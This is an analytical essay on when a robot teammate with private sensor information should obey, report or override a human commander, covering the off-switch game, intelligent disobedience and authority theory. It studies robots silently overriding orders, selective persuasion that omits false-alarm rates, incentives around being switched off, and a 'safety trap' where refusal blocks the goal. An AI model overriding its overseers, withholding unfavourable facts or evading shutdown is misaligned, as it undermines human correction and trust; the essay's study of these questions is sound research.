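# Reasons, obedience and judgment in human-robot teams when only the robot has the information

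## A team, an order and a fact only the robot knows

Human-robot teaming is the study and design of groups in which people and robots work towards a shared goal. Much of the work concerns places that people cannot safely enter or easily see into, such as collapsed buildings, nuclear sites and outer space. A person usually has the authority to decide in these teams, but the robot often has the closer view, so the person in charge can lack information that the robot has. For example, someone directing a search from the street may order the team down a passage that the robot, already inside, has found to be unsafe. The robot then knows a fact that counts against the order, and nobody else in the team knows it.

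Should the robot obey, or report what it has found and wait for an answer? If the robot and the humans still disagree after that, who decides? Roboticists have worked on machines that refuse commands or explain their plans. Psychologists have studied what groups do with facts that only one member has. Philosophers have asked when an order gives its recipient a reason to act and when it is sensible to take someone else's word, but they have nearly always assumed that both parties are people.

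Research on search-and-rescue robots has a standard version of this scenario. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) place a human commander outside a disaster site with a map that the disaster has made wrong, and a robot inside with more recent knowledge of which routes are open. The robot does not report every difference, because the commander has the rest of the operation to run and could not take it all in. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) points out that a commander who judges by the old map may then mistake a sound plan for a poor or even unsafe one. In the version in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the site may also contain other people or robots with whom the robot has to coordinate.

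### The corridor example

In an invented case of the same type, a commander, two rescuers and a robot are searching a damaged building and have time for only one corridor. Three casualties lie at the end of corridor A and two at the end of corridor B. Corridor B is sound, but corridor A will hold with probability 0.8, and if it fails the team reaches nobody. Everyone knows all of this. The expected number of rescues is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 in A and 2 in B, so the commander orders the team into A, which is the right order given what she knows.

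The robot carries a strain sensor whose readings reach nobody else. The sensor warns in 90% of the cases in which A will fail, and also in 10% of the cases in which A will hold. Four things can happen:

| Reading | Corridor A | Probability | Reached through A | Reached through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | fails | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0 | 2 |
| Warning | holds | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 3 | 2 |
| No warning | fails | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0 | 2 |
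| No warning | holds | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 3 | 2 |

The sensor gives a warning with probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. After a warning, the probability that A fails is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and the expected number of rescues is about 0.92 for A and 2 for B. Following the original order would then mean rescuing about 1.08 fewer casualties on average. If the sensor gives no warning, the probability that A holds rises to about 0.97 and the expected number of rescues from A to about 2.92.

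A team that takes B after a warning and A otherwise can expect 0.26 × 2 + 0.74 × 2.92 = 2.68 rescues, up from 2.4. A perfect sensor would raise this to 2.8, so this sensor provides most of the possible gain. In 18 operations out of 100, the team follows a correct warning and saves two people it would have missed. In another 8, the warning is a false alarm, and the team reaches two people when it could have reached three. The policy is still better on average, even though the robot is wrong nearly a third of the times it turns the team towards B.

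How reliable the sensor is matters a lot. A is the better choice as long as its chance of holding is above two thirds. Suppose the sensor gave false alarms in half of the cases where A would hold but still caught 90% of the failures. After a warning, A would then hold with probability 0.69 and be worth 2.07, slightly more than B, so the order should stand.

None of these figures puts a price on danger to the rescuers. They count casualties reached and nothing else.

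### Terms

Here, a robot teammate is a robot that acts towards a goal it shares with people and can choose among actions. The term implies nothing about moral standing. The commander is the person in the team who has the authority to decide and is accountable for the decision. An order, such as "Take corridor A", is a directive from someone with authority that is meant to settle what the recipient does. Obedience is doing what an order demands because someone with authority gave it, without acting on one's own assessment of the case. This definition is narrower than everyday usage. A robot that checks its sensor, finds no warning and enters A because A is the better corridor has complied with the order but has not obeyed it in this sense.

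Information is decision-relevant if it could change which option is best. The strain reading is decision-relevant, but it would not be if it came from the worse sensor in the last calculation. Private information is decision-relevant information that only one member of the team has. After a warning, the corridor team faces what psychologists call a hidden profile, a group task in which the shared information favours a worse option and only the unshared information reveals the best one.

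A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action or a belief. The three casualties are a reason for taking A, and the warning is a reason against it. Explanations and justifications both give reasons, and people easily confuse them. An explanation is an account of why something happened or why someone did it, while a justification is an account of why an action was, or would be, right. If the robot halts at the entrance to A and reports that the strain exceeded its preset limit, it has explained the halt. If an engineer had set the limit far too low, the explanation would be true but the halt would still be a mistake. To justify the halt, the robot would have to compare the corridors and report that B should yield two rescues and A now fewer than one.

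Deliberation is weighing reasons to decide, alone or in a group. In an exchange of reasons, each side offers reasons, can challenge the other's and can change its mind. Testimony, which requires less of the listener, is telling someone that something is so in a way that invites them to believe it on the teller's word, as when the robot radios that A will probably fail and the commander cannot look. Engineers make a related distinction between data and advice. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers, and separated supplying status data from giving recommendations and alerts that shape what a person decides. Transmitting a strain value is supplying status data, and saying "take B" is giving a recommendation.

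A judgment call is a decision that the available reasons do not settle in time, so someone must make it and answer for it. If everyone accepts the sensor's error rates, the commander can calculate what to do after a warning. But if dust may have fouled the sensor, nobody can say how badly, and the casualties have minutes to live, the commander faces a judgment call. An override is a person's instruction to proceed after the robot has objected or refused. Mavridou and colleagues list human override among the basic properties of a team. Other models leave it out. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026), a human leader proposes an action and a better-informed follower either carries it out or does not. The leader can propose again but cannot override the follower's decision.

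### What the robot can show, what it can only state, and what it cannot put into words

The corridor calculation treats the warning as only a signal with known error rates. In practice, a robot's private information can reach other people under very different conditions.

The robot can show the commander some of what it knows. If a crack runs across the ceiling of corridor A, the robot can send her a picture, and the information is then no longer private. She has to trust that the picture is recent and comes from the right corridor, but she can judge the ceiling herself without relying on the robot's opinion.

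The robot can state other information, but nobody can check it in time. The strain reading is an example. The robot can give the value, the position of the beam and the sensor's record, and the commander may understand all of it. But to check the reading, she would have to send in an engineer with a second instrument, and the casualties cannot wait that long. So she must decide how far to rely on the report. If the team had an hour, it could check the same reading, so whether information is of this type depends partly on the deadline.

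Finally, a robot may have information that it cannot put into words. Suppose the warning comes from a learned classifier, a program that has adjusted many internal weights using recordings of floors that later held or collapsed. It returns "unstable", perhaps with a probability, but no explanation of what in the signal led to that output. If its error rates match those of the strain sensor, every number in the corridor example stays the same, and the team should still take B after a warning. But the commander can ask little about the classifier's warning beyond how often it has been right in conditions like these, whereas with a strain reading she could ask which beam is under load, whether a prop would relieve it, or whether the robot's own weight is causing the effect. A guide dog's handler can be in a similar position. In Hornig and Mirsky's example, a dog refuses to step into a crossing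 because of a danger its handler cannot perceive, so the handler learns that something is wrong but may never learn what it was.

The line between stating and merely signalling is not sharp, because a robot's words may not mean quite what a person takes them to mean. Kruijff's *Achieving Common Ground under Asymmetric Agency and Social Sentience* argues that robots and people experience the same scene differently because they have different bodies and sensors, a condition it calls asymmetric agency. It illustrates this with an invented dialogue set in an earthquake-damaged church in Mirandola, in northern Italy, where the actual robots were remote-controlled and did not speak. In the dialogue, a specialist mentions a rubble pile and the robot replies that it can see "some rubble ahead". The wording is deliberately vague, so that the robot reports something that could count as rubble without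 claiming it is the pile the specialist means. The same difficulty arises in the corridor, because a classifier's "unstable" means whatever the people who labelled its training examples counted as unstable, and a structural engineer may judge differently.

### What the people know and the robot does not

The people on the team often have private information of their own. Suppose the commander has just heard that a second crew will certainly reach the two casualties in B. For this team, B is now worth nothing, while A is worth 0.92 expected rescues even after a warning. On casualties alone, the order to take A is right and the robot's objection is mistaken, although it is correct given everything available to the robot. Or the commander may have promised the rescuers never to send them under an unpropped ceiling, which would be a reason against A even before any reading. She may also have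 a view, which no sensor can supply, about how much danger to two rescuers is acceptable for the chance of reaching three strangers.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models this in a warehouse. A robot arm proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. Its depth cameras and force sensors have detected a partly collapsed bracket, which the operator on the floor cannot see. The operator knows how she weighs a toppled stack against faster work, and the robot does not. To her, the retrieval is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if the bracket gives way. She puts the chance of a hazard at 0.3, so the retrieval looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked her to look into it. The robot can foresee that asking would change nothing, and asking carries a penalty, so it does not ask,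 and the stack falls. If both sides treat a request for oversight as a sign that the robot has found a hazard, the operator stops the retrieval. Tong chose the numbers, and no one has tested the model on a warehouse floor, but it shows how this failure can happen without bad faith or stupidity on either side.

*Plan or not* (2014), an early experiment, gave the private information to the person. Nineteen student volunteers each worked with a simulated robot to report casualties in as many rooms as possible within 20 minutes, while also solving visual puzzles that stood in for a commander's other duties. One minute into the task, the participants learned which doors might be blocked. The robot could find this out only by pushing a door and failing to open it. Some participants worked with a robot that planned its own route but could be redirected, and others with one that waited for them to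 choose each action. The teams with the waiting robot reported no more rooms than a planning robot that worked alone without knowing about the doors. The comparison is rough because the solo robot made only three runs. Still, knowing about the doors did not make up for having to direct the robot's every step while solving puzzles.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Researchers apply the word "teammate" to very different machines. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams. In one, a person and a program check faces at the door of a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI carry out aerial reconnaissance. The most common arrangement is one human with one AI, often in a game. The AI advises in 32 of the studies and manages others in only 2. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) adds that earlier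 experiments relied overwhelmingly on single-user chatbots, video-game bots, or people secretly playing the part of the AI. A finding about "AI teammates" may therefore come from a setting with no robot and no order to obey.

Some critics want to drop the vocabulary of teamwork altogether. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers the term "supertools" because he thinks talk of teammates blurs who is responsible and leads designers to imitate human sociability. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023) object that "collaboration" presupposes parties of similar status. They argue that a machine may have wide latitude over means, but some human has always chosen its ends, and that human's interests may differ from those of the people working beside the machine.

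On the other side, Richter and Schwabe (2025) hold that an AI can count as a team member even though it lacks a human-like shared understanding of the work. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, endorses the term "teammate" and wants AI systems to go beyond strict obedience, because a good teammate contributes abilities that the others lack.

Calling the robot a supertool would not solve the corridor problem, because the commander would still lack the reading. But either word can prejudge whether the robot is entitled to a say, since "teammate" suggests that it is and "tool" that it is not. The thin definition, a shared goal and a choice among actions, leaves that question open. It is more vulnerable to the point about who chooses the ends. Suppose the manufacturer, worried about lawsuits, has set the strain sensor to warn at the slightest movement. The robot then only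 partly shares the team's goal, and a commander who knows this has good reason to discount its warnings.

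## Why a robot should obey, and what its private information changes

Four premises support the view that the corridor robot should simply follow its order into A. A team has to act together, and following one person's order is the quickest way to do so. Someone has to answer for the result, and a robot cannot. The commander knows things about the operation that the robot does not. Finally, the robot may be wrong about the ceiling or about what people want from it.

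Coordination matters because a split team may achieve nothing. If the rescuers enter corridor A while the robot enters B, the rescuers lose their sensor and the robot has nobody to carry a casualty out. The team would be just as coordinated if everyone entered B, so the need to coordinate gives the robot a reason to go where the others go, but no reason to think that A is the better corridor.

The philosopher Seumas Miller supports the premise about accountability in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025), where he argues that robots cannot recognise moral considerations or act for their sake, so they cannot morally justify what they do to an authority. Only their operators, designers and owners can answer for it. If the robot diverts the team by itself, the commander has to answer for a choice she did not make. But if the robot enters A and keeps quiet, she has to answer for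 sending people under a ceiling that it could have warned her about. Accountability is therefore a reason both to leave the decision with her and to inform her.

Her wider view of the operation is a stronger reason to obey, because the robot cannot tell from the order what she knows. She would order the team into A whether or not she knew that a second crew was on its way to B.

The robot can be wrong. About 8 of every 26 warnings are false even when the strain sensor works as specified, and a robot can also misread what people want if its model of their preferences leaves something out. But the commander can be wrong too, because she gave her order when A had an 80% chance of holding, and a warning lowers that chance to 31%. The important question is whose judgment is more reliable on the matter at hand, and the best-known philosophical account of authority relies on this kind of comparison.

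### Raz's account of authority

*Challenging Authority*, an essay on the authority of law, sets out a puzzle about obedience. It seems rational to act on the balance of reasons as one sees it, yet an authority can command something that goes against that balance. Obedience then appears to require people to abandon reason. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anything could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that an authority serves the people it directs by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

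An order should therefore rest on reasons that apply to its recipient anyway. The commander should choose A because of the casualties and the state of the ceilings, not because A is nearer her car. The order then replaces those reasons in the recipient's thinking. If the robot calculated 2.4 rescues for A and 2 for B and then added the order as a further reason for A, it would count the casualties twice, because the commander had already counted them when she chose.

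Daniel Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, explains that for Raz such an order combines a reason to do the thing ordered with an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. An authority is normally justified if those who receive its orders would conform better to the reasons that apply to them by trying to follow the orders than by not trying. Raz adds that conforming to those reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. This condition protects people's control over their own lives, and it is hard to see what it would protect in the corridor robot.

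Suppose the commander picks the better corridor in 85 operations out of 100 and the robot, choosing alone, picks it in 70. The robot should then follow her even when it disagrees, unless it can tell which disagreements it is likely to be right about. Private information can let it identify those disagreements.

### Does the warning defeat the order?

The warning does not wholly defeat the commander's authority over the robot, because the robot knows better than she does only about one ceiling. It has learned nothing about the second crew or about how much danger to the rescuers is acceptable.

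The robot's private information may defeat the commander's authority on one point. Raz allows authority to be piecemeal, so a person can be subject to an authority on most matters but not on those where she is the expert. Story's reading of Raz gives a more exact argument for an exception. On this reading, an order excludes only reasons that the authority has already considered, though Story finds Raz unclear on whether it excludes all of them or just those that count against the order. The commander has not considered the warning, so her order does not exclude it.

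Still, the choice of corridor depends on both the ceiling, which the robot knows about, and the second crew, which the commander knows about. The robot is entitled to rely on its reading of the ceiling, but it needs more than that reading to determine where the team should go.

The robot also can't easily tell whether the order still passes Raz's test. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises a further condition in Raz's account, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. After a warning, the robot would have to judge whether following the commander still serves the team's goals better than acting alone. That depends partly on information only she has, though a radio message could settle the question.

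The need to coordinate may fully restore the robot's reason to obey. Suppose a divided team reaches nobody, and the robot turns towards B without a word. If the others follow with probability *q*, turning gives an expected 2*q* rescues, while staying with them in A gives 0.92. Turning is better only if *q* is above 0.46. Rescuers who have trained to follow the commander's voice may well ignore a robot that leaves the group. In that case the robot should go into A with them, even though it would be better if everyone went to B. But this argument applies only to a robot that says nothing. If it reports the warning and the commander changes the order, the whole team goes to B.

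Raz's test also has the odd consequence that the robot seems to have authority over the commander, because she would do better on the question of the ceiling by following the robot than by relying on her own estimate. Stephen Darwall has raised a similar objection using a financial expert, whose instructions a client would do well to follow but who has no right to give the client orders. Owens, in *What is the problem with authority*, describes a relationship that fits the corridor case better. A patient who does what the doctor advises lets the doctor decide, although there is no command or obedience. The commander can likewise let the robot's warning settle whether the team enters A without the robot having any right to command her.

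### Orders as intentions, and robots in roles

Story disagrees with Raz about what an order does, and proposes that it passes on an intention. The commander forms an intention for the robot, and the robot carries it out without deliberating afresh, though it may still deliberate about whether to take orders from this person at all. Story argues that if an order only supplied reasons, its recipient would still have to weigh them against any others and decide, and people often give orders to spare each other that work. An order also differs from advice in presenting an action as something to be done rather than something to consider.

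In Story's main example, his wife telephones to ask him to find a document at home. She tells him to look in the filing cabinet, then under the bed, and then in a drawer of the coffee table, where he finds it. Her orders are useful because she has a better idea of where the document might be, and directing him is quicker than explaining everything she knows. In the corridor, the recipient of the order is the one who knows about the ceiling, so one of Story's reasons for having orders does not apply to it. Orders still save deliberation and keep the team together.

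The two accounts point to slightly different responses to a warning. On Raz's account, the warning is a reason that the order does not exclude, which leaves some room for the robot to act on it alone. On Story's account, the robot is carrying out the commander's intention, so the warning bears on her plan. People who find an obstacle to their own plan reconsider it, but because this plan is the commander's, it seems the robot should first report the obstacle to her. Story does not discuss this case, but the response fits his account well.

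Miller would not apply either account literally to existing robots, which in his view have no beliefs or intentions and cannot choose their ultimate ends. He imagines two men lifting a piano onto a truck and then replaces one of them with a robot. The man's end is to have the piano on the truck, while the robot has a programmed function that this result fulfils. Their lifting the piano together is only analogous to joint action between people. People can control such a robot, but they cannot have institutional authority over it, because being under authority involves duties, many of them moral, which a robot cannot have. So a robot can carry out tasks in a rescue service but cannot hold a role there in the sense that a human rescuer does.

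If Miller is right, the robot does not wrong the commander when it disobeys, and it has no right to a hearing. But its designers must still decide whether a warning makes it stop, turn or send a message. That decision depends on the sensor's error rates and on what the commander knows, just as it would if the robot were a moral agent.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a case for deference that does not rely on a theory of authority. In its model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to maximise U but does not know U. The human knows U and chooses rationally.

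Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and prevents the bad one, so waiting is worth 6. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

The left-hand term is how much better waiting is than switching off, and the right-hand term is how much better it is than acting at once. In the example these are 6 and 4, so waiting beats the next-best option, acting at once, by 4. The incentive to wait is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

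The result depends on the robot being uncertain and the human being competent. A robot that is sure of U has no reason to wait for a human who might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem, because a robot that has no idea what people want is of little use to them.

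*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. That assumption fails in the corridor, where the commander does not know how bad A has become. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow in a footnote that the human and the robot may have different information, but in their example the robot lacks a key fact that the human has.

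Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side have private information. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

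| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission but cannot say which code it has, the user does best to agree only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an assistant that shares the user's goals can have good reason not to defer, even to a perfectly rational user. But if it could tell her which code it had, she would run only matching code, and the average would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2.

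Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without any loss. A side can also decide alone without loss if it already knows everything the other knows. When neither condition holds, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, sometimes surprisingly makes the assistant defer less often when both play optimally. The model covers a single decision with a rational human whom the assistant can consult without penalty.

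### When the robot misreads what people want

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a different gap in knowledge. The human and the robot see the same situation, but only the human knows what she wants, and she sometimes gives orders that don't serve it. The robot can estimate her preferences from her orders so far and choose the action that best fits the estimate. If she has preferred the safer route in nineteen searches and orders the riskier one in a similar twentieth, she may have made a mistake.

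Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as how much better it is expected to do than a robot that obeys every order literally. If the robot reasons ideally from a correct model, this advantage is never negative, and strict obedience is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational and always gives the best order. As the ideal robot learns more, it comes to obey only the orders that are right.

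The advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the human, a robot whose model left out some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model instead included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Suppose that, before any reading, the commander orders the team into B because of a promise to the rescuers about unpropped ceilings. A robot that counts only casualties calculates 2 for B against 2.4 for A. It cannot represent the promise, so it treats her order as a mistake.

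As a partial remedy, Milli and colleagues have the robot obey for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, while it checks whether its model can explain those orders. If the model often fails to explain them, it is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now.

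Their theorem about rational humans does not require the corridor robot to obey, because it assumes that the human and the robot see the same situation. The commander is rational, and her order is wrong only because she lacks the robot's reading. But their warning about incomplete models does apply, because a robot that leaves A on its own initiative relies on a model in which only the number of casualties reached matters.

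### The false-alarm threshold

How often can the sensor give false alarms before silent disobedience becomes worse than obedience? Suppose for now that the commander has no private information and that the others follow the robot wherever it goes. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the proportion of cases in which A would hold but the sensor warns anyway. The sensor still catches 90% of failures. If the robot leads the team to B after every warning, it saves two extra people in 18% of operations and loses one in a fraction 0.8*f* of them. The expected number of rescues is

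2.4 + (0.18 × 2) − (0.8*f* × 1) = 2.76 − 0.8*f*.

Silent obedience yields 2.4, so leaving A is better only if *f* is below 0.45. The formula gives 2.68 at the original rate of 10%, as before, and 2.36 at 50%.

The robot also has to determine which side of the threshold it is on. Suppose its sensor's false-alarm rate is 10% in the laboratory but 50% in dust. If the robot relied on the laboratory rate, it would estimate that disobeying gains 0.28 rescues per operation, when it actually loses 0.04.

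### Why telling the commander is usually better

Now suppose there is a one in four chance that the commander knows of a second crew heading for B. The false-alarm rate is 10% again, and the robot has just received a warning. It can obey in silence, lead the team to B in silence, or report the warning and follow her decision. The expected numbers of additional rescues are:

| What the robot does | No second crew | Second crew on its way | Average |
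|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys silently | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Leaves A silently | 2 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Tells the commander | 2 | 0.92 | 1.73 |

Telling her works best because it brings together the warning and the news about the second crew before anyone chooses. It also keeps the team in one place and leaves the decision with the person responsible for it. The robot can tell her without knowing how likely a second crew is, whereas leaving silently relies on there being none.

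These figures assume that the message causes no delay and that the commander uses it well. Leaving silently is better than telling her if the delay reduces expected rescues by more than 0.23, or if she wrongly dismisses the warning in more than about 29% of the cases where B is the better corridor. Neither problem is a strong reason for silent obedience. If she ignores the warning, the team enters A, as it would have done had the robot said nothing. Silent obedience is better than telling her only if the delay reduces expected rescues by more than 0.81.

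The case for disobedience is therefore strongest when the robot cannot speak in time. If the radio has failed and the others will follow, leaving A is worth 1.50 and entering it is worth 0.92. Often the robot can speak while it acts, for instance by halting at the entrance and reporting the warning. If the commander hears the report and repeats her order, the team needs a rule about whose decision is final.

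### Levels of intelligent disobedience

Intelligent disobedience is the deliberate refusal of an instruction in order to prevent harm or serve the purpose behind it. Mirsky sorts its forms by how much autonomy a system already has:

| Level of autonomy | Ordinary behaviour | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | A factory arm repeats a fixed routine | None, although a faulty motor can make it look disobedient |
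| 1: support | A grammar checker suggests corrections | It corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| 2: occasional | A robotic vacuum cleans a room it has mapped | It refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path |
| 3: limited | A surgical robot sutures and calls the surgeon if something unexpected happens | It pauses the surgeon's own suturing because it has detected bleeding |
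| 4: full, under constraints | A warehouse robot works inside a fenced area | It leaves the area to remove explosives from a fire |
| 5: full | A farm-management system revises its own long-term strategy | It rejects its mission and gives the farm a different purpose |

The corridor robot could act at several of these levels. Refusing to enter A resembles a guide dog's refusal to cross a road, which Mirsky places at level 2. Leading the team to B would mean temporarily taking control, as at level 3. Reporting the warning and letting the commander decide is closest to the ordinary support of level 1 and involves no disobedience. The robot can therefore use its private information without much autonomy.

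Mirsky also describes five steps that lead up to disobedience. The robot keeps a standing goal, such as its handler's safety, and interprets the immediate instruction. It infers the plan behind the instruction and checks that plan against both the standing goal and the immediate one. If it finds a conflict, it mediates by proposing an alternative, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the instruction. For example, a guide robot might find the next turn safe but recognise that the route leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage. It can then propose another route before they reach the crossing. Other roboticists have developed methods for robots to refuse an instruction and explain why.

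Mirsky wants researchers to begin with fully cooperative settings, clear limits on what a robot may do alone, and designers who keep ultimate control. One danger is that people could exploit a robot's ability to disobey to defeat its safeguards. Another appears in Hornig and Mirsky's game, where the follower earns a point for blocking a harmful action and nothing for reaching the goal. The follower may then prefer a set of situations, which they call a safety trap, where it can keep preventing harm forever while the leader never reaches the goal. For example, a rescue robot that earned credit only for avoiding collapses could keep its team safe at the entrance while the casualties died. In their model, the leader can avoid the trap if a safe path to the goal exists, but the model assumes that the follower never mistakes a safe action for a harmful one.

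Many refusals have nothing to do with private information. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a nurse robot that is asked for water but goes to help another patient with signs of cardiac arrest, and an assistant bot asked to send phishing emails. If the person who wanted water had not noticed the emergency, telling them might be enough to change the request. The person ordering the phishing emails already knows what is wrong with them, so a report would add nothing, and the bot has to refuse on other grounds. The paper also proposes a command chain through which the user can override an objection. That would suit the corridor commander, but it would be a poor safeguard against phishing because the sender could override the bot's refusal.

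### Refusing military orders

Military law similarly requires soldiers to obey orders in general, but many countries require them to refuse one that is manifestly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. This duty covers wrongs that anyone present could recognise. A robot's private information, however, can show that an order which looked lawful would have unlawful results. For example, a commander may order a strike on people she believes are fighters when the drone's camera shows they are unarmed civilians. She presumably does not want to kill civilians, so a report from the drone could be enough to stop the strike.

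People disagree about whether a machine could make such a judgment itself. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for ethical autonomy in unmanned systems. Miller replies that a robot can at best follow a non-moral substitute for a moral rule. It might have a rule against firing at bipeds that carry no weapon or do not wear a certain uniform, instead of "do not intentionally kill innocent people". This may work in a conventional war between uniformed armies, but terrorists and spies hide the signs such a rule relies on, and they can change their behaviour once they learn which signs the machine detects. Miller adds that the rule against targeting civilians cannot be applied on its own, because whether a risk to civilians is acceptable also depends on the attack's military necessity, which may depend on another battle or on the war as a whole.

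These objections are strongest against a robot that decides to fire. They are weaker against one that can only hold fire and report what it sees, because its mistakes leave a target alive and a person can still review the decision. But holding fire can still lead to harm if the people in front of the camera are about to attack someone. The corridor robot faces a similar problem, since refusing to enter A protects the rescuers but may leave three casualties without help.

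## What giving a reason is, and whether a robot can do it

When the robot halts at the entrance to corridor A and radios the commander, what she has to do next depends on the form of its message.

| Type of message | What the robot says | What the commander can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "The strain on the second beam is above the warning level." | Revise her estimate that A will hold, or ask how good the sensor is |
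| Explanation | "I stopped because the strain passed my preset limit." | Predict when the robot will stop again, or find a fault such as a badly set limit |
| Justification | "Stopping was right, because B should now yield two rescues and A fewer than one." | Judge the robot's conduct, or dispute the comparison |
| Reason addressed to her decision | "The strain counts against sending the team into A. Do you know of anything that outweighs it?" | Weigh it against what she knows, answer it, or reject it |
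| Attempt to persuade | "Nobody will forgive you if that ceiling comes down." | Give in or resist, and wonder what the robot has left out |
| Command | "Take the team to B." | Comply or refuse, with nothing new to weigh |

The same words can serve as a report, an explanation or a reason. "The ceiling in A is failing" is a report if the commander has asked about the ceiling, an explanation if she has asked why the robot stopped, and a reason if she is about to choose a corridor. The messages differ in how they can go wrong. The report is wrong if the strain is normal. The explanation can be wrong even when the strain is high, if the robot actually stopped because of a jammed wheel. The reason can be true and relevant and still be outweighed by something the commander knows, such as that the second crew is on its way to B. The command fails because the robot has no authority to give it.

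Persuasion is hard to tell apart from giving a reason, since a persuader can stick to the truth. Suppose nearly a third of the robot's warnings are false, and it never mentions this because commanders who know it choose B less often. B is still the better choice after a warning, so the omission usually does no harm. But a commander who doesn't know about the false alarms won't think to ask about dust on the sensor. A robot giving her a reason would mention the false alarms, even though they weaken its case.

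### Reasons as invitations

In *Reasoning*, the philosopher Anthony Laden (2012) bases his account of reasoning on this openness to rejection. He starts from Mr Collins's proposal to Elizabeth Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*. Mr Collins lists his reasons for marrying. When Elizabeth refuses him, he dismisses the refusal as mere words, because he can see no reason for it. On the usual view, reasoning means following sound principles, so he is reasoning and she is not. Laden thinks Mr Collins fails to reason, because nothing she says can affect him.

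For Laden, to reason with someone is to invite her to see things in a certain way. The invitation has to make sense to her, come in good faith and leave her free to reject or criticise it. The speaker must be as willing to change his mind as he hopes she is to change hers. Commanding someone, deferring to her or ignoring what she says therefore doesn't count as reasoning with her. Laden also rejects the idea that reasoning compels people to yield to the better argument.

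A robot that answered every reply from the commander by repeating the strain reading would behave like Mr Collins. If she tells it about the second crew, it should recalculate and drop its objection. A robot that gave way whenever she disagreed would fail too, because she could learn nothing about the ceiling from its agreement.

On this account, commands and invitations have different kinds of authority. Titus Stahl (2012) explains in a review of the book that a command relies on authority that already exists and changes what someone is bound to do whether or not they agree at the time. An invitation gets whatever authority it has from the response to it. The commander's order has the authority of a command, while the robot's warning can have only that of an invitation.

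Stahl doubts that the second kind is enough. People often demand a justification rather than invite one, because they think they are owed it. He also argues that a reason must have some authority whether or not anyone accepts it. The corridor example supports this, since the strain makes A a worse choice even if the commander ignores the radio. Laden's account is more convincing about how two parties should treat each other's reasons than about what makes something a reason.

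They also disagree about decisions. Laden holds that reasoning is open-ended and that deciding is not part of it, although a decision may result. Stahl replies that people exchange reasons largely to find out what those reasons support. He suggests that a collective decision could be a shared commitment to treat a question as settled, together with a reason not to reopen it, though usually one that can be overridden. Stahl's account fits a rescue team much better, because the team needs an answer within minutes and must be able to reopen the question if a beam starts to move.

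### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that the robot cannot give the commander a reason, even if it does everything Laden asks: reports the strain, listens to her and changes its recommendation when she gives it good grounds. They argue that giving reasons requires a kind of responsibility that machines cannot have.

They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion. For Brandom, making a claim is an action that commits the speaker to its consequences and to defending it if challenged. Someone who claims that a thing is made wholly of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. Some consequences are practical. Brandom describes a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire but would not think of grabbing a favourite toy and leaving. The child says the sentence without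 grasping what it means. Speakers also keep track of one another's commitments and hold one another to them, so making claims is a social practice.

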